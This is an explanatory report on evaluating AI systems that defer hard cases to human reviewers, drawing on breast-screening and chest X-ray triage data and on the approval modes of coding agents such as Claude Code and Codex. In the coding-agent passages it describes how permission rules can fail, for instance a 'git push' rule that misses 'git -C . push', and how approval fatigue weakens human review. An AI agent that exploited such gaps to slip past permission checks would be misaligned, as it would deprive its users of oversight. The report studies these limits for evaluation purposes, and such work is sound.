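# Evaluating AI systems that hand hard cases to people

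## Systems that hand hard cases to people

Some AI systems decide the cases that look easy and pass the rest to a person. Their makers often cite this division of labor as the reason the systems are safe. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) notes that researchers were already studying the idea in 1970, asking when a classifier (a program that sorts cases into categories) should decline to answer. In that work, a declined case simply incurred a penalty. Later work also considered the person who receives the case. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (2024) credits Madras and colleagues with framing this step as "learning to defer" in 2018. Because the person can also be wrong, an evaluator then has more to measure.

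A breast screening trial at the Reina Sofía University Hospital in Córdoba, Spain, tested a reading plan that relies on Transpara, software that scores each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) for the likelihood of cancer. According to BiotechHunter's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs*, a copy of the trial's registry record, two radiologists read every exam that scores above 7, with the software's help. No radiologist looks at exams that score 7 or lower, so women with those scores would get an all-clear without a person checking their exams.

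Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, writes software and runs commands on its user's computer. According to Anthropic, in Manual mode the agent stops and asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. The prompt shows the command and a short description, such as "Run the test suite". Anthropic lists the possible answers: yes, yes and don't ask again about this command, yes and switch to a mode with fewer prompts, or no. Commands that only read, such as listing a folder or searching a file, mostly run without a prompt.

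Both systems have the same parts. A *handover rule* sorts cases into two groups. The machine decides *kept cases* with no person looking, and *handed-over cases* go to a *reviewer*. The reviewer is a radiologist in the Córdoba system and the agent's user in Claude Code. The rule is often a threshold on a score, as in Córdoba, but OpenAI's coding agent Codex uses a boundary instead. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex works freely inside a sandbox, a walled-off area that the operating system enforces, and asks before editing files outside the workspace or running a command that needs the network.

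*Coverage* is the share of all cases that the machine handles itself. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) defines it as the expected value of a selection function g(x), which equals 1 when the machine answers case x and 0 when it abstains. Coverage depends on what counts as a case. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs (AITIC)*, the Córdoba trial excluded women with breast prostheses or with signs or symptoms of cancer, so coverage among the trial's exams would overstate coverage among all the women a hospital examines. The choice of what to count matters even more for an agent. If an agent has 100 commands to run and asks a person about ten of them, its coverage is 90%, although those ten may carry nearly all the danger.

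### Three layouts

In one layout, the machine decides some cases without human review, so nobody can catch its errors on those cases before they take effect. The Córdoba rule works this way, and so does ChestLink, a program for chest X-rays. Its maker, Oxipit, says that it issues final reports alone when it is highly confident that an image is normal and leaves anything with the slightest suspicion to the hospital's radiologist. Online fraud detection often uses the same layout. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that processes most of a merchant's thousands of daily purchases, while analysts see only a small fraction, say 5%, of the most difficult.

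A second layout changes how much review a case gets. European programs usually have two people read each mammogram. In the Swedish MASAI trial, as Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues (2025) describe it in *ESR Essentials*, the software sent low-risk exams to one reader and high-risk exams to two. A person still read every exam, so coverage in the strict sense was zero, but low-risk exams no longer got a second reading.

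An AI system can also shift radiologists' attention without changing how many of them read each exam. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied German software that tags some exams "normal" in the radiologist's worklist, though radiologists still read them. If a radiologist judges an exam unsuspicious but the software rates it highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert marks the region and the radiologist has to reconsider. The software thus hands the case back after the radiologist has made a decision. An evaluator of such a system has to check how the tags affect reading, since a "normal" label could make a radiologist less careful.

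In the third layout, the machine proposes and a person must approve. Claude Code's Manual mode works this way for risky actions, as does Codex for actions that would go outside its sandbox. If the person does nothing, the command does not run, whereas an exempted mammogram stays cleared. But the reviewer sees the machine's proposal before forming a view, unlike two independent readers of a mammogram.

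Products mix these layouts, and a user can move between them with a keystroke. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's auto mode has a second AI model review actions in the user's place, and recent versions start interactive terminal sessions in this mode. If the second model blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in total, the agent goes back to prompting the user. OpenAI offers a similar setting, in which a reviewer agent rules on eligible approval requests. An action that one model proposes and another clears is a kept case, because no person has looked at it. An evaluator therefore learns little from hearing that an agent asks for approval without also knowing which mode it was in.

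### The basic measures

A small table of counts is enough to define the accuracy measures. The numbers are invented except for the cancer rate, 7 per 1,000 women, which the European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019) uses for its own table of outcomes. In this example, software sorts 10,000 exams and keeps those it considers low-risk.

| | Cancer | No cancer | All exams |
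|---|---|---|---|
| Handed over to radiologists | 63 | 2,937 | 3,000 |
| Kept and cleared by software | 7 | 6,993 | 7,000 |
| All exams | 70 | 9,930 | 10,000 |

Coverage is 70%. *Prevalence* is the share of cases that contain what the program is looking for, here 70 in 10,000, or 0.7%. *Sensitivity* is the share of positive cases, here cancers, that the test catches. The software handed over 63 of the 70 cancers, so its sensitivity is 90%. (Machine-learning papers call this "recall", a word that means something else in screening.) *Specificity* is the share of healthy cases that the test correctly clears, here 6,993 of 9,930, or about 70%.

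The two *predictive values* group exams by the machine's decision. Of the 3,000 exams it handed over, 63 came from patients with cancer, a positive predictive value of 2.1%. Of the 7,000 it cleared, 6,993 came from healthy patients, a negative predictive value of 99.9%.

That last figure is nearly worthless on its own, because a program that cleared all 10,000 women without looking at a single image would score 99.3%. The sensitivity of 90% is far more informative. It means the software sent home one in ten of the women who had cancer. The sensitivity of the whole program will be lower still, since the radiologists will miss some of the 63 cancers they receive. *Whole-system error* counts the mistakes in final outcomes, whoever made them.

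Predictive values also change with prevalence. If the same software, with the same sensitivity and specificity, sorted a group in which 7% of women had cancer, its positive predictive value would rise from 2.1% to about 19%, and its negative predictive value would fall to about 99%. A predictive value measured at one hospital or on one set of test commands therefore does not apply to another where the target is more or less common.

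*Calibration* means that a score's stated confidence matches actual frequency, so that among exams given a 2% chance of cancer, about two in 100 turn out to show cancer. A handover rule can work without it. Geifman and El-Yaniv point out that for their purposes a confidence score only has to rank cases correctly, with likelier errors scored lower, and the absolute probabilities can be wrong. But someone then has to measure how many errors a given cutoff lets through, using cases with known answers. Reading the error rate directly from the score is safe only if the score is calibrated.

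### How European breast screening works

Much of the best evidence on handing over cases comes from breast screening, partly because screening programs already had a system for passing doubtful cases between people. These programs invite women without symptoms. Eisemann and colleagues describe how screening works in Germany. Each woman has four images taken, two of each breast, and two radiologists read them independently. If either finds something suspicious, both readers and a head radiologist discuss the case at a consensus conference. If they still find it suspicious, the program *recalls* the woman for further assessment, which may involve ultrasound, more X-ray views or an MRI scan. Some recalled women go on to have a biopsy. The *recall rate* is the share of screened women who are recalled.

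Reading procedures differ between countries. Some programs use *arbitration*, in which a third reader settles a disagreement. Under the standard procedure in the Córdoba trial, two radiologists read independently without seeking consensus. In the UK, the two readers may be radiologists or radiographers, according to the ISRCTN registry entry for a British study, *Can we use an artificial intelligence system to improve the quality* (2022).

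Consensus and arbitration exist because a second reader can raise false alarms as well as catch cancers that the first would miss. As the European Commission explains, recalling every woman whom either reader flagged would necessarily lower specificity, meaning that more healthy women would go through extra tests.

A screening program finds out about its false alarms soon, when further tests find no cancer, but it finds out about its misses slowly, through *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a negative screen and before the next one. Readers overlooked some of these cancers on the images, while others grew afterward. The wait is long because the European guidelines suggest screening women aged 50 to 69 every two years. Studies in the European Commission's review followed women for one to three years, and the Commission warns that this difference affects the sensitivity they report.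 Longer follow-up gives missed cancers more time to surface, but it also picks up more new cancers that no reader could have seen.

The guidance in force in July 2026 stays close to this human structure. The European Commission suggests using double reading rather than single reading, supporting the two readers with AI, and not replacing them with one reader plus AI. It rates the certainty of the evidence for both AI recommendations as very low. Neither recommendation covers an exam that nobody reads. Schiaffino and colleagues, writing for the European Society of Breast Imaging, likewise treat AI as an optional aid whose findings a radiologist may always overrule, which a radiologist cannot do for an exam they never open.

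### What "it asks a person when unsure" assumes

The claim that a system is safe because it asks a person when unsure depends on at least four conditions. The system must detect that the case is hard, a person must be free to take it, that person must judge it well, and the answer must arrive in time to affect the outcome.

Detecting hard cases is difficult because models go wrong for more than one reason. Hendrickx and colleagues separate ambiguous cases from novel ones. In an ambiguous case, the available information may not settle the answer. For example, a cancer and a harmless lump can look alike on an X-ray, and more training images of the same kind will not fix that. A novel case differs from anything in the training data, perhaps because a sensor broke, the population changed or someone built the example to deceive the model. A model can give a wrong answer to a novel case with a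 high confidence score, and that score will then not trigger a handover.

Written rules have the same gap. Anthropic warns that a Claude Code rule for commands beginning "git push", which sends code to a shared server, does not match the same operation written as "git -C . push". The agent is more cautious with commands it cannot fully parse and asks the user about them, as it does with any command longer than 10,000 characters.

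Whether a person is free depends on *review capacity*, the number of cases reviewers can judge in a given time at acceptable quality. Leitão and colleagues object that learning to defer finds the best decision-maker for each case separately and ignores how many cases that person already has. They add that training the model and the handover rule together makes the model specialize in the cases it will keep, so it cannot competently take over the fraud analysts' cases if the analysts become unavailable. Anthropic says that when Claude Code runs with nobody present, it denies by default any action that needs approval and that the user has not allowed in advance. This leaves some work undone, which is usually tolerable for a script but not for a screening program, where someone must eventually read the mammogram.

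Even when a reviewer is available, the case may be hard for people too. Leitão and colleagues relay an argument from Madras and colleagues that people can be just as inaccurate as the model on the cases where the model is least sure, and that it may be better to send them other cases, where they have an advantage. Oxipit says it limits its software to normal images partly because radiologists disagree about subtle findings, which leaves the contested images to the radiologists who disagree about them. The reviewer may also be inattentive, even when the case is easy. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which users who approve one command after another stop looking closely at what they approve.

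How quickly a person must answer varies widely. A mammogram can wait for days. A self-driving car that meets a situation it cannot handle needs its driver within seconds, and Geifman and El-Yaniv, who use this example, hope the driver is awake. A coding agent can wait indefinitely without doing harm, but the wait holds up its user. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes asking before every file write and command as a safe default that also prevents anyone from starting a large task and walking away. Some developers respond by switching the permission checks off entirely.

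If each of the four conditions held 95% of the time, independently of the others, all four would hold only about 81% of the time. The conditions probably aren't independent, though, because meeting one can make others harder to meet. A more cautious handover rule sends reviewers more of the hard cases, but it also lengthens the queue, so reviewers have less time for each case and answer later.

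## Errors of the machine and errors of the whole system

When a system hands hard cases to people, the easiest figure to report is the machine's accuracy on the cases it keeps. That figure leaves out what people do with the other cases, and a developer can raise it by making the machine keep fewer.

### Error on kept cases

Researchers who study *selective prediction*, in which a model may decline to answer, call the error on kept cases *selective risk*. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) defines it as the expected loss, with declined cases counted as zero, divided by coverage, the share of cases the model answers. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, selective risk is the share of kept cases that the machine gets wrong.

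When the confidence score helps distinguish correct answers from errors, a stricter threshold removes a larger share of the errors than of the correct answers among those the machine keeps, so selective risk and coverage both fall. A *risk-coverage curve* plots selective risk against coverage for every possible threshold. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) credits El-Yaniv and Wiener with formalizing this trade-off in 2010.

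Breast screening supplies a real curve. Bergan, Larsen and colleagues (2024), in *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study*, ran Transpara, the software from the Córdoba trial, on 99,489 past exams from Norway's screening program. It scored each exam from 1 to 10. The program's records showed 883 cancers, found either at screening or within two years of it. Suppose the software had cleared every exam up to a certain score with no radiologist looking. Their counts give these results:

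| Scores cleared | Coverage | Cancers among cleared exams | Error on kept cases, per 1,000 | Share of all cancers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.5% | 16 | 0.8 | 1.8% |
| 1–5 | 55.4% | 59 | 1.1 | 6.7% |
| 1–7 | 70.8% | 85 | 1.2 | 9.6% |
| 1–9 | 89.5% | 179 | 2.0 | 20.3% |
| 1–10 | 100% | 883 | 8.9 | 100% |

The curve stays low for most of its length and then rises steeply, because nearly 80% of the cancers have a score of 10. An uninformative score would give a flat line at 8.9 per 1,000. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a paper on identifying molecules, uses such a flat line as its baseline for judging confidence scores.

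The low error rates in the second-to-last column can mislead, as the last column shows. Clearing scores 1 to 9 produces only two errors per 1,000 kept exams, yet those errors amount to a fifth of all the cancers. Radiologists had not found most of these cancers either, though. Of the 59 with scores from 1 to 5, 44 were interval cancers, so clearing those exams would have meant missing 15 cancers that existing practice detected.

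The usual summary of the curve is the *area under the risk-coverage curve* (AURC), the integral of selective risk over coverage from 0 to 1. A lower area is better. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes the area as the average error on kept cases across evenly spaced levels of coverage, and as an estimate of the error to expect if someone picked the coverage at random. For the Norwegian exams, joining the points for all ten scores with straight lines gives an area of about 1.5 per 1,000.

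But nobody picks coverage at random. More than a third of that 1.5 comes from coverage above 89.5%, where the software would be clearing the exams it rated most suspicious. The figure is therefore little use to a hospital that would never let the software clear those exams.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object that the area also gives too much weight to errors made with high confidence. If a machine makes one error in ten cases and is more confident about it than about any other case, the error is in the kept pile at every level of coverage, and at the lowest level it is the only case in the pile. It then contributes (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10)/10, or 0.29, to the area. Moving the error from first to second place in the confidence ranking reduces its contribution by 0.10, to 0.19, while moving it from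 ninth to tenth reduces it by only about 0.01.

To fix this, Traub and colleagues propose *generalized risk*, which divides the errors on kept cases by all cases instead of by kept cases. Each one-place move in the example then changes the area by the same 0.01. When they compared 13 confidence scores on six data sets, the new measure substantially changed the rankings on five of the data sets. They recommend it for developing methods. For a system already in use at a fixed threshold, they consider selective risk at that threshold informative, for instance when telling a patient how far to trust an accepted result.

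Selective risk still needs to be reported with its coverage. In the Norwegian data, a vendor could cut the error on kept cases from 2.0 to 0.8 per 1,000 without improving the software, by clearing only exams with a score of 1. At the extreme, *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that a system that hands over every case has zero coverage and an undefined risk, since there are no kept cases to divide by.

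The same problem arises when researchers compare language models. Some models learn during training when to decline a question, which fixes their coverage at a single level. Others answer only when a confidence score clears an adjustable threshold. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) adjusts the threshold until both kinds answer the same share of questions, then compares their errors. A vendor's claim that a new version makes fewer errors on kept cases should likewise be tested with both versions keeping the same share of cases.

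### Adding the people

Whole-system error has three parts:

whole-system error = c × e_k + (1 − c) × e_h + L

Here c is coverage, e_k is the machine's error on the cases it keeps, and e_h is the share of handed-over cases that reviewers judge wrongly. L is the share of all cases that go wrong because a reviewer's answer came too late or never came. It excludes cases the reviewer judged wrongly, so that no case is counted twice. The first term, c × e_k, is the generalized risk of Traub and colleagues.

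L has to be measured in outcomes, not minutes. In LungIMPACT, a randomized trial at five English hospital trusts, AI flagged chest X-rays so that radiologists could read those first. But UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led the trial, reports no significant reduction in the time to a cancer diagnosis. The example below sets L to zero, which favors the system.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 cases are dangerous, such as cancers or destructive commands. The machine handles 8,000 cases itself and misses the 10 dangerous ones among them. It hands the other 2,000 to reviewers, who catch 80% of the 90 dangerous cases among them.

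| | Cases | Dangerous cases | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept by the machine | 8,000 | 10 | 10 |
| Handed over to people | 2,000 | 90 | 18 |
| Whole system | 10,000 | 100 | 28 |
| People reading everything, at 85% sensitivity | 10,000 | 100 | 15 |

The machine is right on 99.875% of the cases it keeps. Counting only misses, the formula gives 0.8 × 0.125% + 0.2 × 0.9% = 0.28%, or 28 missed cases in 10,000. People reading all 10,000 at 85% sensitivity would miss 15. The system therefore misses nearly twice as many dangerous cases as the people it partly replaced, even though its maker could truthfully advertise that the machine is right on 99.875% of the cases it keeps.

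To break even, the system must catch 85 of the 100 dangerous cases. The machine has already missed 10, so the reviewers can miss only 5 of the 90 they receive, which requires a sensitivity of 85/90, or about 94%. The system's sensitivity is 0.9 × s, where s is the share of those 90 cases that the reviewers catch, so it cannot exceed 90%. If the machine had missed more than 15 dangerous cases, the system could not have broken even, even with perfect reviewers.

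The reviewers would also have to improve. If they caught 85% of the handed-over cases, as they did when reading everything, the system would still miss between 23 and 24. Whether people do better or worse on a pile of preselected cases is an empirical question.

The same example shows how the machine's score can improve while the whole system does worse. Suppose the developer lowers coverage to 6,000 cases to make the machine safer, and the extra 2,000 handed-over cases include 5 of the 10 dangerous ones that the machine used to miss. The error rate on kept cases falls by a third, from 0.125% to 0.083%. Reviewers now have 4,000 cases, 95 of them dangerous. If the doubled load lowers their sensitivity from 80% to 74%, they miss about 25, and the system as a whole misses about 30 instead of 28. The system misses more dangerous cases than before if reviewers' sensitivity falls below about 76%.

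The comparison changes when false alarms are counted as well as misses. If people wrongly flag 5% of harmless cases, they would raise 495 false alarms when reading everything, but only about 96 in the original system, where they see 1,910 harmless cases. Counting both kinds of error equally, the system would make 124 errors, compared with 510 for people reading everything. Whether the system is better depends on how many false alarms are as bad as one miss, and someone has to decide that before adding the two together.

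### The whole-system sum with real exams

Larsen, Aglen and colleagues (2022), in *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms*, did this sum for 122,969 past exams from another part of Norway. Two radiologists had read each exam without AI. The researchers then added Transpara's scores and worked out what 11 ways of dividing the work would have produced. Six of their results, including ordinary double reading, show the pattern:

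| Who reads what | Cut in reading volume | Cancers found at screening | Women recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists read everything | none | 752 | 3,896 |
| AI clears scores 1–5, two radiologists read the rest | 50% | 735 | 3,201 |
| AI clears scores 1–7, two radiologists read the rest | 70% | 719 | 2,564 |
| AI clears scores 1–9, two radiologists read the rest | 90% | 653 | 1,437 |
| AI clears scores 1–5, one radiologist reads the rest | 75% | 651 | 2,669 |
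| AI alone decides whom to recall | 100% | 555 | 3,896 |

In the second and fifth rows, the software keeps the same exams and makes the same errors on them. Its risk-coverage curve and its position on that curve are also the same. Yet the plan with one person reading the handed-over exams finds 84 fewer cancers than the plan with two. That loss is about five times the 17 cancers lost by clearing the low scores, and measuring the software alone would not reveal it.

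Human double reading is also imperfect, with a sensitivity of 78.6% if the 205 interval cancers count as misses. Some of these cancers were in exams that radiologists had discussed at a consensus meeting and dismissed. When AI clears exams with scores of 1 to 5, 45 such cancers remain among the exams that reach consensus. Radiologists who could see a high AI score might recover more than the 17 cancers lost, but they might also recover none, since some of the 45 may not have been visible yet.

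The calculation reuses decisions that radiologists made while reading every exam. It assumes that they would judge an exam the same way if the easy ones were removed from their worklist, and Larsen and colleagues call for prospective studies for reasons like this. Their table is best read as an estimate of the effect of the division of labor if radiologists' behavior doesn't change.

### Chest X-rays and the choice of denominator

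Chest X-rays are the other main area where automatic all-clears have been tested. Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, tested a commercial program, Annalise CXR, at five NHS hospital sites in the UK over 12 months. In this silent trial, the program ran in the background without affecting care. It processed 63,083 X-rays of adults and called 12,422 of them normal. Experts reviewed the cases where the program and the radiologists' reports disagreed and found 31 clinically significant misses, which the paper reports as a rate of 0.05%.

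The 0.05% rate is the 31 significant misses divided by all 63,083 X-rays. But 50,661 of those would still go to a radiologist, so the program could not wrongly clear them. Dividing by the 12,422 X-rays it would have cleared gives 0.25%, or one in 400. Both rates are correct. A hospital that takes 100,000 chest X-rays a year can use the first to expect about 49 significant misses, while a patient whose X-ray was cleared automatically needs the second.

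The trial's reported negative predictive value of 94% means that about 6% of the cleared X-rays, roughly 750, had a radiologist's report labeled abnormal. This rate is much higher than one miss in 400 because it counts every abnormal label as an error, however trivial the finding. Some labels were also wrong, and the reviewers excluded 412 errors made by the language software that had sorted the reports. If all 412 were among the 750, about 340 real disagreements remained, and the experts considered 31 of them clinically significant.

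Negative predictive value also depends on prevalence. By the trial's rates, about 47% of the X-rays had abnormal reports, so a program that cleared every X-ray without looking would have had a negative predictive value of about 53%. In breast screening, a program that did the same would score above 99%. The 94% is therefore evidence that the program can distinguish normal X-rays from abnormal ones, whereas a similar figure in a screening program would not be.

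The program flagged 80% of the X-rays as abnormal, and people would still have to read all of those. About 43% of the flagged X-rays, nearly 22,000, had normal reports. The program's sensitivity was 97%, but its specificity was 35%, so it flagged almost two-thirds of the normal X-rays. Storey and colleagues conclude that nearly a fifth of exams could move down the reading queue. The share of hours saved would probably be smaller than a fifth, since an obviously normal X-ray is likely to take less time to read than a doubtful one.

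Radiologists in the NHS trial read every X-ray as usual, so the trial measures the program's contribution to whole-system error but not the reviewers'. Data from other hospitals give a rough idea of the reviewers' contribution. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, software compared 25,104 chest X-rays with their reports, and an external radiologist checked every mismatch. The radiologist found 47 X-rays, or about 0.2%, with clinically relevant findings that the reports had left out. At that rate, radiologists reading the 50,661 flagged X-rays in the NHS trial would overlook about 95 relevant findings, about three times the program's 31. The comparison is loose because the hospitals and definitions differ, and the 47 include only omissions that the software flagged. Still, it suggests that most of the missed findings in such a system would be on X-rays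 that a person had read.

### Earlier studies of automatic normal reports

*Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, a 2023 Danish study by Plesner, Müller and colleagues, tested a commercial tool on the X-rays of 1,529 patients at four hospitals, with thoracic radiologists supplying the reference labels. The tool missed 10 of 1,100 abnormal X-rays, while the hospitals' original reports missed 299 of 1,078. For critical abnormalities, the tool missed 1 of 617 and the reports missed 39 of 597. According to the Radiological Society of North America's news item *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-Rays*, the tool's one critical miss was a subtle pneumonia in a 44-year-old man, and the original report had also called that X-ray normal.

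But the Danish tool achieved this by clearing very few X-rays. Plesner and colleagues report that it correctly cleared 28% of normal X-rays, which made up only 7.8% of all X-rays because most of these hospital patients had abnormal ones. The tool cleared 130 X-rays in total, of which 10 were abnormal, so its error on kept cases was nearly 8% even though its sensitivity was 99.1%.

*Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026), a review of 11 such studies, lists the 28% as the share of X-rays that the Danish tool sorted automatically. Most other figures in the same column are shares of all X-rays, and on that basis the Danish figure should be about 8.5%.

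The review's counts, many of them reconstructed from published accuracy rates, also show that error on kept cases is a poor way to compare programs tested on different populations. Subramanian and colleagues studied about a million X-rays in India, of which only 0.3% were abnormal. The program cleared 99.8% of the X-rays with an error on kept cases of 0.1%, but it missed a third of the abnormal ones. In Sridharan and colleagues' study at a Singapore hospital, where 61% of the X-rays were abnormal, the error on kept cases was 5%, but the program missed only 2.4% of the abnormal ones. Choosing by error on kept cases would therefore favor the program that missed a much larger share of abnormal X-rays.

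*Real-World Performance of Autonomously Reporting Normal Chest Radiographs in NHS Trusts* (Smith, Naunton Morgan and colleagues, 2023) examined a program already reporting X-rays as normal at two British trusts. The researchers were all affiliated with its maker, Behold.ai. Over six weeks the program handled 4,654 X-rays requested by family doctors, and the researchers set the thresholds afterward so that it cleared 20% of them. Auditing radiologists found that 36 of the 930 cleared X-rays were abnormal. Smith and colleagues report a discrepancy rate of 0.77%, again with all X-rays as the denominator, but the rate among cleared X-rays was 3.9%.

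The auditors judged none of the 36 errors clinically significant. Ten X-rays showed long-standing bone abnormalities such as old rib fractures, and nine were poor-quality images that the study's rules counted as abnormal. Under a definition of "normal" closer to the one the hospitals' clinicians used, the count fell to 22, so more than a third of the errors depended on how the study defined the term. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, a British article from 2026, still lists defining "normal" among the key issues. Because the auditors labeled only the cleared X-rays, nobody could calculate the program's sensitivity, which requires knowing the total number of abnormal X-rays.

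### Severity and subgroups

A count of misses doesn't distinguish a missed tumor from a missed old rib fracture. A second Danish study led by Plesner, *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (2024), tested whether machines and people miss the same kinds of things. The researchers set the AI's threshold so that its sensitivity matched that of the radiology reports, 87.2%. At that threshold, the AI and the reports each missed 158 of 1,231 abnormal X-rays. A thoracic radiologist graded how serious each miss was without knowing whether it came from the AI or a report.

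| Severity of the missed finding | Missed by AI | Missed by radiology reports |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 27 | 14 |
| Clinically significant | 51 | 44 |
| Clinically insignificant | 80 | 100 |

RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024) describes a critical miss as roughly one that would make the grader phone the referring doctor at once. The AI made almost twice as many critical misses as there were in the radiologists' reports, a difference unlikely to be due to chance, although the total number of misses was identical. Plesner thinks this is because radiologists read an X-ray in light of the patient's situation and the AI does not. The AI needed a sensitivity of about 95.4% to bring its critical misses down to the reports' level. A rule that accepts a machine once it matches human sensitivity would therefore have accepted one that did more harm. One person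 did all the grading, so the exact counts are less certain than the overall pattern.

For the formula, this means weighting each error in each term by the harm it does, instead of simply counting errors. The weights matter at least as much for a coding agent, where one wrongly approved command might leave a stray file behind and another might delete a database.

Averages over groups of people can also mislead. Bergan and colleagues sorted the Norwegian women by breast density, since dense tissue can hide a tumor and raises the risk of having one. If the software cleared scores 1 to 9, the overall error on kept cases would be 2.0 per 1,000. From their counts, it would be 1.0 per 1,000 for women with the fattiest breasts and 2.9 for women with the densest. The software gave a score of 10 to 79% of all cancers in the fattiest group and 76% in the densest, so it is not obviously worse at reading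 dense breasts. But cancer was more than twice as common among the women with dense breasts, so an all-clear with the same score left them at higher risk.

The software's results also differed between hospitals. It gave its top score to 94.8% of screen-detected cancers in Stavanger and 85.6% in Bergen. Some researchers now try to control the error on the cases the machine keeps separately for each group, as in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026). This is hard to do in screening because there are so few cancers to count. The figure of 2.9 per 1,000 for the densest breasts is based on 15 cancers, from a study of nearly 100,000 exams.

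## The rule for when to hand a case over

The Norwegian figures show what happens at each possible threshold. Choosing one also requires weighing the effort of a review against the harm from a mistake.

### The cost threshold

Suppose a review costs c, a wrong action costs w, and a correct action costs nothing. If the machine has probability p of being right about a case, acting on its answer costs (1 − p) × w on average. Handing the case to a reviewer who is always right costs c. Handing over is therefore cheaper when

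c < (1 − p) × w, or equivalently p < 1 − c/w.

If a mistake costs four times as much as a review, the threshold is 1 − 1/4, or 75%. When the machine is 70% likely to be right, acting costs 0.3 × 4c = 1.2c on average, where c is the cost of a review, so the machine should hand the case over. At 80%, acting costs only 0.8c on average, so the machine should act. If a mistake costs 100 times as much as a review, the threshold rises to 99%.

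The rule goes back to work by C. K. Chow in 1970. Chow's version sets the penalty for an error at 1 and the penalty for declining to answer at c, so the machine answers only when its confidence exceeds 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with c = 0.2. A classifier that sorts cases into positive and negative then answers "positive" when the probability of a positive is above 80%, "negative" when it is below 20%, and declines in between.

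*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that the rule is optimal only if the exact probabilities are known, which is impossible in practice. But *Classification with Rejection* points out that the machine only needs to know which side of the threshold a case is on. With a threshold of 80%, it makes no difference whether the true figure is 88% or 96%. Small errors near the threshold also do little harm, because acting and handing over have almost the same expected loss there. The harm is greatest when the machine is confident and its estimate is far too high. Suppose the threshold is 75% and the machine estimates that it is 80% likely to be right, so it acts. If the true figure is 70%, its expected loss is 0.2c more than if it had handed the case over. If the true figure is 40%, the difference is 1.4c.

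The rule applies to each case, and the average over all the cases the software keeps can lead to a different cutoff. Suppose that missing a cancer in the Norwegian exams is as bad as having to read 400 exams (an invented figure). The software should then clear an exam only if the chance of cancer is below 1 in 400, or 2.5 per 1,000. Exams with scores of 6 and 7 contain about 1.7 cancers per 1,000, so the software could clear them. Those with scores of 8 and 9 contain about 5 per 1,000, so radiologists should read them. Tens of thousands of very safe exams lower the average for scores 1 to 9 to 2.0 per 1,000, so a cutoff based on that average would wrongly clear the exams with scores of 8 and 9.

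### When the reviewer can be wrong

A reviewer who errs with probability q adds an expected cost of q × w to the price of the review. Handing over is then cheaper when

c + q × w < (1 − p) × w, or equivalently p < 1 − q − c/w.

If mistakes still cost four times as much as reviews, a reviewer who is wrong 10% of the time lowers the threshold from 75% to 65%, and one who is wrong 25% of the time lowers it to 50%. The second reviewer should get no cases in a yes-or-no task, because a machine with sound probabilities is always at least 50% likely to be right about its answer. Raising the threshold above 50% for this reviewer adds cost, and raising it above 75% also adds errors, even though a higher threshold looks more cautious.

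The Norwegian exams show how much this can matter. About 55,000 of them had scores from 1 to 5, and 59 of those, or about one in 930, were from women with cancer. If radiologists caught every cancer, reading these exams would be worthwhile whenever missing a cancer was more than about 930 times as bad as reading an exam. But the screening program found only 15 of the 59 cancers, so radiologists read about 3,700 exams for each cancer they found. The work would then be worthwhile only if missing a cancer was more than about 3,700 times as bad as reading an exam. Counting false alarms would raise that figure.

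Studies of handing over often assume a perfect reviewer. In *Fail Fast, or Ask*, Zellinger and Thomson (2025) tested language models on 500 hard math problems and handed over those on which a model wrote the longest reasoning. For one model, Qwen3 235B, handing over 7.5% of the problems cut the error rate on the rest from about 3% to 1%. Zellinger and Thomson assumed that a human expert would answer the handed-over problems "instantly and perfectly".

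In Zellinger and Thomson's results, the handover reduces total errors only if the expert gets fewer than about 25% of the handed-over problems wrong. The model alone got 2.8% of all the problems wrong. After the handover, its errors on the problems it keeps make up about 0.9% of the total, so the gain disappears if the expert's errors add another 1.9 percentage points. The expert handles 7.5% of the problems, and 1.9 is about a quarter of 7.5. As Zellinger and Thomson note, the expert's error rate on the difficult problems is what matters, and an expert's overall record may be a poor guide to it.

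### Learning to defer

The formula so far uses one value of q for every case, but reviewers are better at some cases than others. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a model that looks for melanoma, a skin cancer, and is poor at spotting the kind that lacks pigment. A fixed threshold would send those cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at them, the model should decide despite its uncertainty.

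Suppose a fifth of the cases are unpigmented, one mistake counts as much as four reviews, and the doctor is wrong about 10% of the time overall. The fixed threshold is then 65%.

| Kind of case | Machine right | Doctor right | Cost if the machine decides | Cost if the doctor decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpigmented | 60% | 55% | 1.6c | 2.8c |
| Pigmented | 70% | 99% | 1.2c | 1.04c |

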